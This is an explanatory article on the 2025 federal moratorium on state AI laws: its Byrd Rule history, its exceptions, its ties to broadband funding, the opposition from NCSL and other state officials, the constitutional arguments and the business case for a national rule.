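# State legislators, NCSL and the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

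## What the moratorium would have done

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws for ten years. The provision, which became known as the moratorium, would have covered both existing and future laws. State officials of both parties opposed it, while business groups argued for one national rule. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Its supporters have since tried other ways to achieve the same goal.

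The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a bipartisan body that represents state and territorial legislatures in Washington, was among the opponents. Committees of legislators draft its positions, and the full membership votes on them at a business meeting. Each jurisdiction has one vote, and a position needs three quarters of the votes to pass. Neither party controls three quarters of the legislatures, so NCSL can lobby only for what Republican and Democratic state legislators both want, which is often to defend states' powers against Congress.

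### Why it was in a budget bill

The House attempted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, as the Constitution allows when the two conflict. Congress often preempts state law by setting a national standard that states must follow. The moratorium contained no such standard, so it would have suspended state rules with no federal rules to replace them unless Congress passed some later.

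Republicans put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Such bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which bars "extraneous" provisions. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), traces the rule to section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act. A provision is extraneous if, for instance, it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy effect. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions violate the rule, and senators need 60 votes to keep one that does.

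A ban on enforcing state laws spends no federal money by itself, so the drafters in both chambers paired it with federal spending. The House paired it with $500 million for new computer systems at the Department of Commerce. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, presented the ban as a way to "protect the integrity of this project", according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The Senate paired it with the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, through which the same department grants states about $42.45 billion to extend fast internet service.

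### The ban and its exceptions

Section 43201(c) of the House-passed version would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in her memo *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that legislatures could still have passed AI laws, though they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

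The ban's reach depended on three definitions. An AI model was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The broadest term, "automated decision system", covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". An ordinary credit score probably fits that definition, whether or not anyone would call it AI.

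Paragraph (2) let states keep enforcing laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to speed its adoption by streamlining licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement and similar procedures.

The moratorium would have barred states from placing substantive requirements on AI, including rules on design, data handling, civil liability and taxes, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law imposed them "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions. The second exception would have covered a rule against deceptive advertising that applies to every product, but not a duty that applies only to chatbots. Fees and bonds would have had to be reasonable, tied to cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems. The House-passed text also exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

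The drafting is flawed because the clauses on easing deployment, neutral rules and fees are joined by "and". Read literally, a law had to satisfy all of them to escape the ban. A general consumer-protection statute is neutral and charges no fee, but it would fail because it was not enacted to promote AI. Supporters read the exceptions more broadly. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the neutrality clause to suggest that general laws could still apply to AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, likewise told a House hearing that states would be free to use consumer-protection laws that do not target AI. Their reading was plausible, since the neutrality clause would have almost no effect if a law also had to promote AI. A court could also have held that a general statute does not "regulate" AI and so falls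 outside the ban. But courts might have rejected these arguments. In The Markup's *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, said it was reasonable to read the exceptions as sparing privacy law but risky to count on courts agreeing.

The House had changed the text shortly before the vote. The committee version, printed in U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1* (2025), covered any law "regulating" AI, lacked the words about interstate commerce and had no exception for criminal penalties. The later text also dropped "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, which probably changed little because "tool" and "data system" stayed in. The new commerce wording ties the ban to Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. It may also exclude systems that a state agency builds for its own use. Cantwell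 thought the ban would not reach such systems but would reach laws on how agencies buy and use commercial AI.

### Two state laws run through the text

Utah's H.B. 452 regulates mental health chatbots. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed it in late March 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*), and it took effect on May 7, two weeks before the House vote. The law, now the chapter *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) of the Utah Code, forbids suppliers to sell or share users' identifiable health information or anything users type, with narrow exceptions for sharing. It also limits advertising inside the conversation. The chatbot must disclose that it is not human before first use, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks.

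The moratorium would have left Utah's H.B. 452 in the code but unenforceable until 2035. The law regulates products that it defines by their use of generative AI, and suppliers offer such products across state lines, so the ban would have applied. The exception for laws that ease deployment would not have covered H.B. 452, because the law exists to protect users. The neutrality exception would not have covered it either, because it imposes data-handling and disclosure duties on AI alone. The statute expressly excludes tools that give only scripted output, such as guided meditations, so a comparable non-generative product does not have to meet those duties. The penalties are administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, injunctions, repayment of money, and civil penalties of up to $5,000 for defying an order. None of these is criminal, so the exception for laws with criminal penalties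 would not have applied.

Utah's H.B. 452 would be exempt from the moratorium only if the "and" were read as "or". The law charges no fee, so it would then qualify under the fee clause alone. Nearly every other AI law in the country would qualify too, and a court seems unlikely to accept that reading.

Under the committee text, it was uncertain whether states could enforce laws that make it a crime to produce AI-generated sexual images of children. A law covering such images however they were made had a fair claim to be neutral, but defence lawyers could argue that the moratorium blocked one that singled out AI. The House-passed text made clear that states could prosecute under either kind of law. A committee spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed this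 kind of enforcement.

The exception covered only the criminal penalty, however. If the same statute let victims sue, that part would have been blocked unless it counted as neutral. Cantwell's memo lists civil remedies for sexual deepfakes among the provisions that would have been blocked, along with civil rules on deepfakes in political advertising in Washington, Montana and Arizona. On its face, the House text would have let Utah keep its chatbot duties by making a breach a misdemeanour, so the states most willing to prosecute would have kept the most power.

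The largest uncertainty was how the moratorium would affect privacy law. Cantwell counted 17 states that let consumers opt out of profiling, meaning automated processing that predicts things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. Steve Elkins, the Democratic legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy act, told IAPP that the moratorium would probably block the act's profiling provisions even though they never mention artificial intelligence, because profiling techniques lie on a continuum from regression to neural networks. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, expected privacy laws to survive, partly because most companies already comply with them. Elkins's view is closer to the definition of an automated decision system, while Walke's argument is more about who would bother to sue. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* raised a similar doubt about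 Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision in mid-May by a vote of 29 or 30 to 24 (reports differ). Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike it before the floor vote, but the Rules Committee blocked the attempt. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

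The House's blanket ban would likely have broken the Senate's Byrd Rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the moratorium to BEAD funding instead. His version, reproduced in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the programme, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred the department from committing funds to any state that did not comply with the moratorium.

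| | Committee text | House-passed text | Senate text of June 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Those "regulating" AI | Those "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce | As in the House-passed text |
| General laws | Spared if they treat comparable non-AI systems the same way | As in the committee text | Spared if "generally applicable", including common law |
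| Criminal penalties | No exception | Spared | No exception |
| Means of pressure | Direct ban | Direct ban | Ban tied to BEAD grants |

The Senate wording gave general laws more protection than the House wording, since it dropped the comparison with non-AI systems and named common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence. However, it gave criminal laws less protection. Cantwell's memo, which covered the House and Senate texts together, treated criminal deepfake laws as safe from the moratorium, but no clause in the June 5 Senate text clearly protected them.

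### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Cruz maintained that the moratorium would bind only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's release *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the programme "optional" and said it would not affect technology-neutral laws. If he was right, a state could keep its AI laws by declining the money. An even split would have given each of the fifty states $10 million.

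Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, replied that the text applied to the entire programme, citing Utah as an example. The Commerce Department had already obligated (legally committed) $317 million to the state, but Utah had not yet committed the money to the companies that would build the networks. In her reading, one new subsection barred Utah from doing so until it certified its compliance with the moratorium, and another let the department take back ("deobligate") the grant from a state that did not comply, then offer it again with the moratorium as a condition.

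Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, accepted only part of this. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, read the freeze as limited to money made available after enactment, which favours Cruz. But the power to take money back applied to "grant funds", with no limit on when or from which appropriation a state had received them. A state that accepted any share of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant. A state that refused the new money still faced some risk, because if the department withdrew an old grant, for example for poor performance, any replacement funds would carry the condition. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, read the clawback the same way.

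The critics had the stronger argument about the clawback. Cruz could point to what he intended, but the clause lacked the short limiting phrase that would have put that intention into law. Under Bullock and Arnold's reading, Utah would have risked $317 million to get about $10 million.

### The parliamentarian's review

The parliamentarian first cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21. By then the text called it a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, though it still lasted ten years (Axios, 2025). Within days she had reopened her review over whether a state that refused to comply would lose access to the $500 million or to the full $42 billion. Cantwell told reporters that the Republicans had been told to rewrite the text, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the provision,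 called the new review "unusual but wonderful".

The parliamentarian answered on June 27. Senate Democrats announced that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, and Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) took this to mean that the text had to explicitly exclude the older BEAD money. Under the rule, a promise not to enforce AI laws can be a term of a grant that the bill itself funds, but it is much harder to describe as a term of grants that Congress funded in 2021.

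Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, identified a further problem that the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on. The text flatly forbade states to enforce AI laws, and courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore have sued to block a state law, or raised the moratorium as a defence when a state sued it. They argued that a right for private parties to sue is not a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and proposed making the loss of the new money the only penalty. When they checked on the afternoon of June 30, the latest version of the bill still had both problems. Senators were already voting on amendments that day, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed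 over whether all $42.45 billion was at stake.

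## The case made by NCSL and other state officials

NCSL had settled its position on federal AI law nine months before the moratorium appeared. At its annual meeting in August 2024, members approved an AI resolution introduced by Representative Jason Saine, a North Carolina Republican. In his draft, reproduced in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024), Saine warned that preemption could interfere with states' efforts to meet the needs of their residents and businesses. He wanted Congress to consult the states when drafting AI laws and not to "usurp" their power over matters they have traditionally overseen. The vote was unanimous, according to Tabin's *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (2025), so NCSL's staff could oppose the moratorium at once without consulting the members again.

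### NCSL's letters and testimony

NCSL's chief executive, Tim Storey, wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on May 13, the day it took up the bill. NCSL (2025) announced the letter on May 14, a few hours after the committee had approved the moratorium. In the letter, which IAPP quoted at length, Storey called the moratorium "an infringement on states' authority to effectively legislate" on AI and a violation of the Byrd Rule.

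On May 21, the day before the House vote, Barrie Tabin, who leads NCSL's technology lobbying, testified to a committee of the Vermont House. Tabin listed the kinds of law at risk, including rules on algorithmic bias, deepfakes, scams against older people, and the noise and energy costs of data centres. The list was probably too broad, because a noise limit usually applies to a data centre whatever its computers are doing, so the exception for neutral laws should have covered it. Tabin also described the moratorium as a ban on enacting laws, although the text barred only their enforcement. But Tabin described the exceptions accurately, including the one for criminal penalties, which some other critics left out.

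NCSL wrote to congressional leaders on June 5, the day Cruz released the version that tied the moratorium to BEAD grants. On June 24 its governing body, the Executive Committee, wrote to the Senate. NCSL (2025) named its president, Wayne Harper, a senior member of the Utah Senate, as the leading signatory. Harper and another signatory, Barry Usher of Montana, are Republicans. Two Democrats, Marcus Evans of Illinois and Brian Patrick Kennedy of Rhode Island, also signed, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*.

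By then NCSL was objecting to more than the loss of state authority. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, NCSL's officers warn of harm to children's privacy and disruption to "critical infrastructure investments", meaning broadband. Harper had a direct interest in both, since Utah stood to lose either its chatbot protections or, on the critics' reading of the Senate text, its broadband grant.

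### The arguments

NCSL mainly argued that AI raises questions in areas that states already govern. Storey's letter mentioned fraud, education, the workforce and public safety. When a landlord, school or insurer starts to use AI, the state agency that oversees it has to decide whether existing rules are enough. The moratorium would have let the agency apply general rules but not write new ones specifically for AI.

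Storey also called states "vital laboratories of democracy", meaning that one state can try a policy and others can learn from it. In a letter dated June 3, 260 state legislators added that Congress could learn from the states too and write better federal laws. Even a failed bill can be informative. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) gives the example of California's SB 1047, which would have made AI developers reduce the risk of catastrophes and pay for harm if one occurred. Large companies that had told Congress they favoured oversight opposed the bill once it had a real chance of becoming law. In 2025, though, there were few results to learn from. Utah's chatbot law was new, and most of Colorado's AI Act, the broadest state law, was not due to take effect until February 2026.

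The legislators also argued that states act faster than Congress. NCSL counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico in the 2025 sessions. That count is weak evidence of useful activity because most bills die, and supporters of the moratorium could cite it as proof of a problem. Privacy is a better comparison, since Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while many states have passed their own. The 260 legislators cited this record on privacy and social media when they objected to waiting for Congress to act on AI.

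Their strongest argument was that no federal rules would replace the blocked state laws, which matters even if states regulate badly. Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester and legislators from six other states, writing with the New York University professor Gary Marcus, warned that states could not have acted "even if AI systems cause measurable harm". They gave discriminatory lending, unsafe self-driving cars and invasive workplace surveillance as examples. Tom Kemp, who heads California's privacy agency, said in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, "There's nothing to fall back on." Kemp exaggerated somewhat, because on most readings general laws on discrimination and negligence would have survived. But a state that found a gap in those laws could not have closed it with a civil rule aimed at AI.

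Opponents also complained that nobody could tell which laws the moratorium covered. Tabin could say only that it would "quite possibly" cover laws protecting children on social media. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, thought it might even cover a city's formula for deciding which buildings to inspect first. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), she also noted that the text expressly blocked documentation requirements, which even some advocates of a pause had been willing to keep.

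Daniel Pietragallo, a former lawyer in the Colorado attorney general's office, told IAPP how a state might get around the moratorium. Colorado's AI Act treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, so the state could sue over the same conduct under its general consumer law and "leave the words 'automated decision making' out". The company being sued would presumably reply that the state was enforcing the AI Act under another name. Courts would have had to decide case by case, with legal costs for both the states and the companies that the moratorium was meant to help.

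State officials also objected that the Senate version used broadband money to coerce them. Withholding the money would have taken internet connections from people who had no part in writing their state's AI laws. On June 26 six associations of state and local governments wrote that the condition "unfairly penalizes communities", particularly rural ones, which need the money for services such as telemedicine and distance learning.

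### Who else wrote to Congress

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on May 16. Because they enforce consumer law, they stressed that people would lose protections and Congress would put nothing in their place. The association of state securities regulators sent a letter the same day that called the moratorium a "non-budgetary provision" and cited testimony at the committee's meeting that it would fail the Byrd Rule (NASAA, 2025). A bipartisan group from the California Legislature (2025) wrote to House leaders on May 20.

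The letter of June 3 had the most signatures. According to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, its 260 signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all fifty states. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in the South Dakota Senate, signed first. The signatories objected that the moratorium would halt laws already in force. *State lawmakers oppose proposed 10 year freeze on AI laws regulations* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes their examples, which include protections for patients and artists and rules on how governments buy technology.

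Organisers were partly responsible for the near-perfect party balance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, from the Transparency Coalition, lists four other groups that helped, including Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The signatories were only about 3.5% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the letter shows that opposition existed in both parties everywhere, but not how common it was. NCSL's resolution is better evidence of that because it passed without dissent, although members voted on preemption in general, before anyone had proposed the moratorium.

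On June 23 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and other state privacy enforcers wrote to Senate leaders. Fox Rothschild's *Six state attorneys general object to proposed AI enforcement moratorium* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont signed the letter. The signatories argued that existing privacy laws deal with much of the harm AI can do to privacy, and that addressing the remaining risks could not wait ten years.

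NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, signed a June 26 letter to Congress with the Council of State Governments, the National Association of Counties, the National League of Cities, the US Conference of Mayors and the International City/County Management Association. NCSL did not sign. The signatories represent states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities. Many of the officials in these associations buy and run AI systems, and they told Congress they already used AI in traffic management, permitting and public safety.

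Seventeen Republican governors, including Sarah Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, asked the party's leaders in Congress on June 27 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Their letter probably mattered most to Republican senators, because the governors supported the rest of the bill and President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure rules as laws that Congress would suspend while it waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". They also objected that Congress had buried the change in a budget bill without a proper public debate.

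Not all state officials opposed the moratorium. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, had expressed public reservations when he signed his state's AI Act in 2024. His spokesman told IAPP that Polis generally supported a moratorium to give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution". Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, joined the 40 attorneys general in opposing it and then sent Congress his own letter.

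### What the opponents would have accepted

The moratorium's opponents differed on what Congress should do instead. NCSL wanted a federal floor, a national minimum standard that states may exceed. Tabin asked for "a strong baseline of rights and safety protections" that states could add to. In a 2024 draft, Saine did not mention a minimum standard and asked only that federal law support states in passing their own laws.

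NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) contains a fuller statement, which NCSL's technology committee took up in August 2025. The statement opposes "any attempt" to preempt state AI laws but also calls for a strong federal baseline. Taken literally, these demands conflict, because a federal minimum displaces any state law that allows what the minimum forbids. NCSL presumably means that it opposes a federal standard that states may not exceed. It has kept both demands in its 2026 policy.

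The attorneys general were open to federal regulation as long as they shared in enforcing it. Weiser began *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* by repeating their offer to work with Congress. Their condition is easier to meet than NCSL's, because Congress could write a single national rulebook, forbid states to add to it, and still let attorneys general take violators to court. Such a law would preserve much of the attorneys general's role but little of the legislators'.

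The six associations opposed preemption most strongly, urging Congress to oppose "any future attempts to preempt" state and local AI policy. Cities and counties had reason to be stricter than the states, since a federal floor that only state legislatures could exceed would be of little use to a city council.

The 260 legislators asked Congress only to drop preemption from "this year's reconciliation package", and the governors also limited their request to that bill. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said preempting a targeted set of state laws was open to debate if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. A bill with real national standards could therefore have split the coalition, with some attorneys general and Republican governors willing to negotiate and the associations rejecting it outright.

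### Whether Congress had the power

Some opponents also believed the moratorium was unconstitutional. Guffey asked whether it was "really constitutional to remove the states' rights to protect their own citizens". Hester's group suggested that it conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. NCSL was more careful, and Tabin told the Vermont committee only that a court might review the moratorium and that nobody had yet filed a challenge.

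Congress can regulate most AI under its power over interstate commerce. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* cites *Gonzales v. Raich*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana grown at home for personal use, because such use in total affects a national market. Goodman doubted that the power would cover an educational AI product that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. That position is hard to defend after *Raich*, and the House text in any case covered only systems "entered into interstate commerce".

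The more serious objection is based on the anti-commandeering doctrine, under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The Supreme Court used it in *New York v. United States* to stop Congress from making states regulate radioactive waste, and in *Printz v. United States* to stop it from making state officers enforce a federal gun law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Court extended the doctrine to federal laws that forbid states to act. A federal statute had barred states from authorising sports betting but had not made betting itself illegal. The Court struck the provision down because it neither restricted private parties nor gave them any rights, so it could only be an order to the states.

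On its face, the moratorium resembles the betting law in *Murphy*, since it says that no state "may enforce" certain laws and places no duties on AI companies. Just Security concluded that it was "not a close case". Omer Tene, a technology lawyer who is critical of the "avalanche" of state AI bills, told Bracy that he also saw a conflict with *Murphy* (*House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*).

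The Airline Deregulation Act poses a difficulty for this view. Its text says that states may not enact or enforce laws on airlines' prices, routes and services. Despite that wording, the Court in *Murphy* called it a valid preemption law because it gives airlines a right to operate free of such state rules. Just Security replies that the airline law belongs to a comprehensive federal scheme, whereas no federal scheme governs AI. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) makes a similar point, comparing the moratorium to field preemption, in which federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Hung argues that Congress has a weak claim to have occupied a field it has not regulated.

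Riggs answers both in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Courts look for a thorough federal scheme when a statute does not mention preemption and they have to infer what Congress intended. The moratorium was explicit, so courts would not have needed to infer its intent. Riggs adds that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal scheme, and that a scheme would not cure a real order to the states. Congress regulates gun sales extensively, but the Court still struck down the order in *Printz*. He argues that the moratorium would have given people and companies a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. He thinks a broad ban without federal standards would be unwise but within Congress's power.

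Riggs has the stronger argument where private companies are concerned. The betting law gave nobody any new freedom, because it required states to keep their own bans. The moratorium would have freed AI developers from state duties, much as the airline law freed airlines. The private right to sue that Arnold and Bullock saw as a weakness under the Byrd Rule would therefore have helped defend the moratorium under *Murphy*.

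The states' case would have been stronger for laws that govern their own agencies. Goodman mentions a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Blocking such a law would stop a legislature from instructing its own officials without freeing any company from a duty, which looks much more like the order that *Murphy* forbids. A court could have protected those laws and let the rest of the moratorium stand.

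The Senate version raised a separate question about Congress's power to attach conditions to grants. Just Security accepts that Congress could use money to encourage states to follow federal AI policy. But Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* notes, citing *NFIB v. Sebelius*, that a condition is invalid if a state has no real choice but to accept it. In that 2012 case, Congress had threatened to withdraw all of a state's funds under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless the state expanded it. Those funds made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. In 1987 the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21.

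If only the new $500 million was at stake, the condition was plainly lawful, since a state can refuse $10 million. Even Utah's full $317 million is about 1% of one year's state budget, far less than the threatened loss of Medicaid funding. The states would have done better to argue that Congress may not add a surprise condition to money it has already granted, as the clawback clause arguably did. They could also have objected that chatbot rules are unrelated to laying fibre-optic cable, although Cruz had weakened that objection by letting states spend the money on AI infrastructure.

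The legal case against the moratorium was therefore weaker than many opponents suggested, and a lawsuit might have saved only some state laws after years in court. The political case did not depend on the legal one, because Congress can choose not to use a power it has. State lawmakers told Pluribus News that they were taking their concerns to their own members of Congress (*GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*), and the governors' letter reached Republican leaders four days before the Senate voted.

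## The case for one national rule, and where the two sides part

Business groups asked Congress to keep the moratorium that state officials wanted dropped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business federation, sent the largest of their letters to Senate leaders on June 9. Five other national associations and more than 150 state and local business groups signed it. The five national associations represent career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment, so the letter came mostly from businesses that buy AI rather than build it.

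### The supporters' case

They argued mainly that complying with many laws at once, which they called a patchwork, is expensive. Finding out what a statute requires costs a firm of ten people about as much as a firm of ten thousand, so the burden is far greater for the small firm. The Chamber cited its own 2024 survey, in which 25% of small-business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), whose members are more than 80% small businesses, wrote on June 24 that inconsistent state rules protect "entrenched power", presumably because large companies can afford to follow them. Two days later NVCA (2025), the venture capital investors' association, told the Senate majority leader that contradictory laws posed "existential risks" for early-stage companies.

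Both groups also warned about China. NVCA expected inconsistent laws to drive capital and talent abroad, and the Consumer Technology Association contrasted the American patchwork with China's centralised AI strategy. This argument fits poorly with the one about small firms, because the companies that compete most directly with China's leading developers are large and can pay for lawyers. Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute made a better version of the China argument in testimony to a House subcommittee that September, after the Senate vote. He wanted Congress to block state rules on the most advanced models first, partly because state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge security risks.

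The supporters' favourite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for taxes. The Consumer Technology Association credited such laws with letting the internet grow. But the 1998 Act restricted only taxes, and states continued to enforce their consumer laws online. It ran for three years at first, and it let states that already taxed internet access continue. Thierer also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode a broad class of state rules, but within a detailed federal scheme for regulating telephone companies.

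Finally, supporters wanted to give Congress time. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, described the moratorium as a temporary pause during which the federal government could develop a national approach.

Governor Polis was the most useful Democratic ally of the moratorium's supporters because he had signed Colorado's AI Act. In his May 2024 signing statement, which Thierer quotes, Polis wrote that the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition. A year later he backed the moratorium. Thierer quotes two other Democratic governors, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York, who worried about states adopting different rules. Neither endorsed a moratorium in the quoted remarks, and New York enacted its own law on advanced models before the end of 2025.

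### Whether experiments stay within a state

In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try such experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". NCSL uses the phrase "laboratories of democracy" without that condition.

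The Chamber argued that AI laws do not meet it. Companies want to sell one product nationally, so they build it to comply with the states that regulate AI, and customers in states without AI laws get the restricted version too. Thierer pointed to nearly 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York. He argued that if one or two large states set the rule for everyone, a state that prefers lighter regulation cannot run its own experiment.

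This objection is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company followed the strictest state's rules, each would face one demanding standard instead of fifty. Companies face both problems only when no single state is strictest on every point, as with California and Colorado. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules that both states will begin applying on January 1, 2027 to automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. California's rules exempt most small companies and cover only systems that decide without real human involvement. Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and to systems that merely help a person decide, provided the output affects the outcome. But California requires a fuller advance notice and generally requires companies to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.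 A national lender that wanted one procedure would have to combine the stricter requirements from each state.

Whether a state AI law has effects outside the state depends on what it regulates. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so a state rule on how to train or test it has effects everywhere. A rule on how AI is used can be confined to one state, since an employer can send a notice to applicants in Colorado and not to those in Kansas. Thierer accepted much of this distinction when he proposed that Congress preempt state rules on developing AI but let states police harmful uses through general laws. The moratorium would have blocked AI-specific rules on both development and use.

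State officials replied that they coordinate. According to Fox Rothschild, the six attorneys general who wrote to the Senate on June 23 called fears of a patchwork overstated because states build on one another's laws. Senator Hester of Maryland told IAPP that many legislators were trying to align their bills to give businesses more certainty.

Laws on companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with users, later gave some support to this. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 such laws that year, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that most build on laws California and New York passed in 2025, though they differ on whether companies must verify users' ages and involve parents. Thierer could fairly say that the two states he named had led the way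 again. But the Republican legislatures chose to follow them, which is different from California's rules reaching their residents through products built to comply with those rules.

### How large the patchwork is

The supporters' figure of more than 1,000 bills was accurate, and it was nearly double NCSL's 550 mainly because trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from a firm that follows state legislatures, shows the number rising from under 200 in 2023 to about 1,200 in 2025. NCSL's final count for 2025 was 589 bills aimed at the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI, for a total of 210.

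Far fewer bills became law. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, put the 2025 total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states, while Brennen counted 159. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Hayden (2026) found that only 26 of the new laws required AI companies to do anything.

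| Count for 2025 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,136 | Hayden |
| Bills aimed at the private sector | 589 | IAPP |
| Bills that could affect companies' development or use of AI | 210 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| AI laws enacted | About 100 to 159 | Jamison and Palacios Figueroa; Brennen |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden |

Hayden also reviewed 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, placed specific duties on developers or on businesses using their systems. Many of the rest had little to do with compliance, including 43 budget measures that funded things like university AI programmes and wildfire forecasting.

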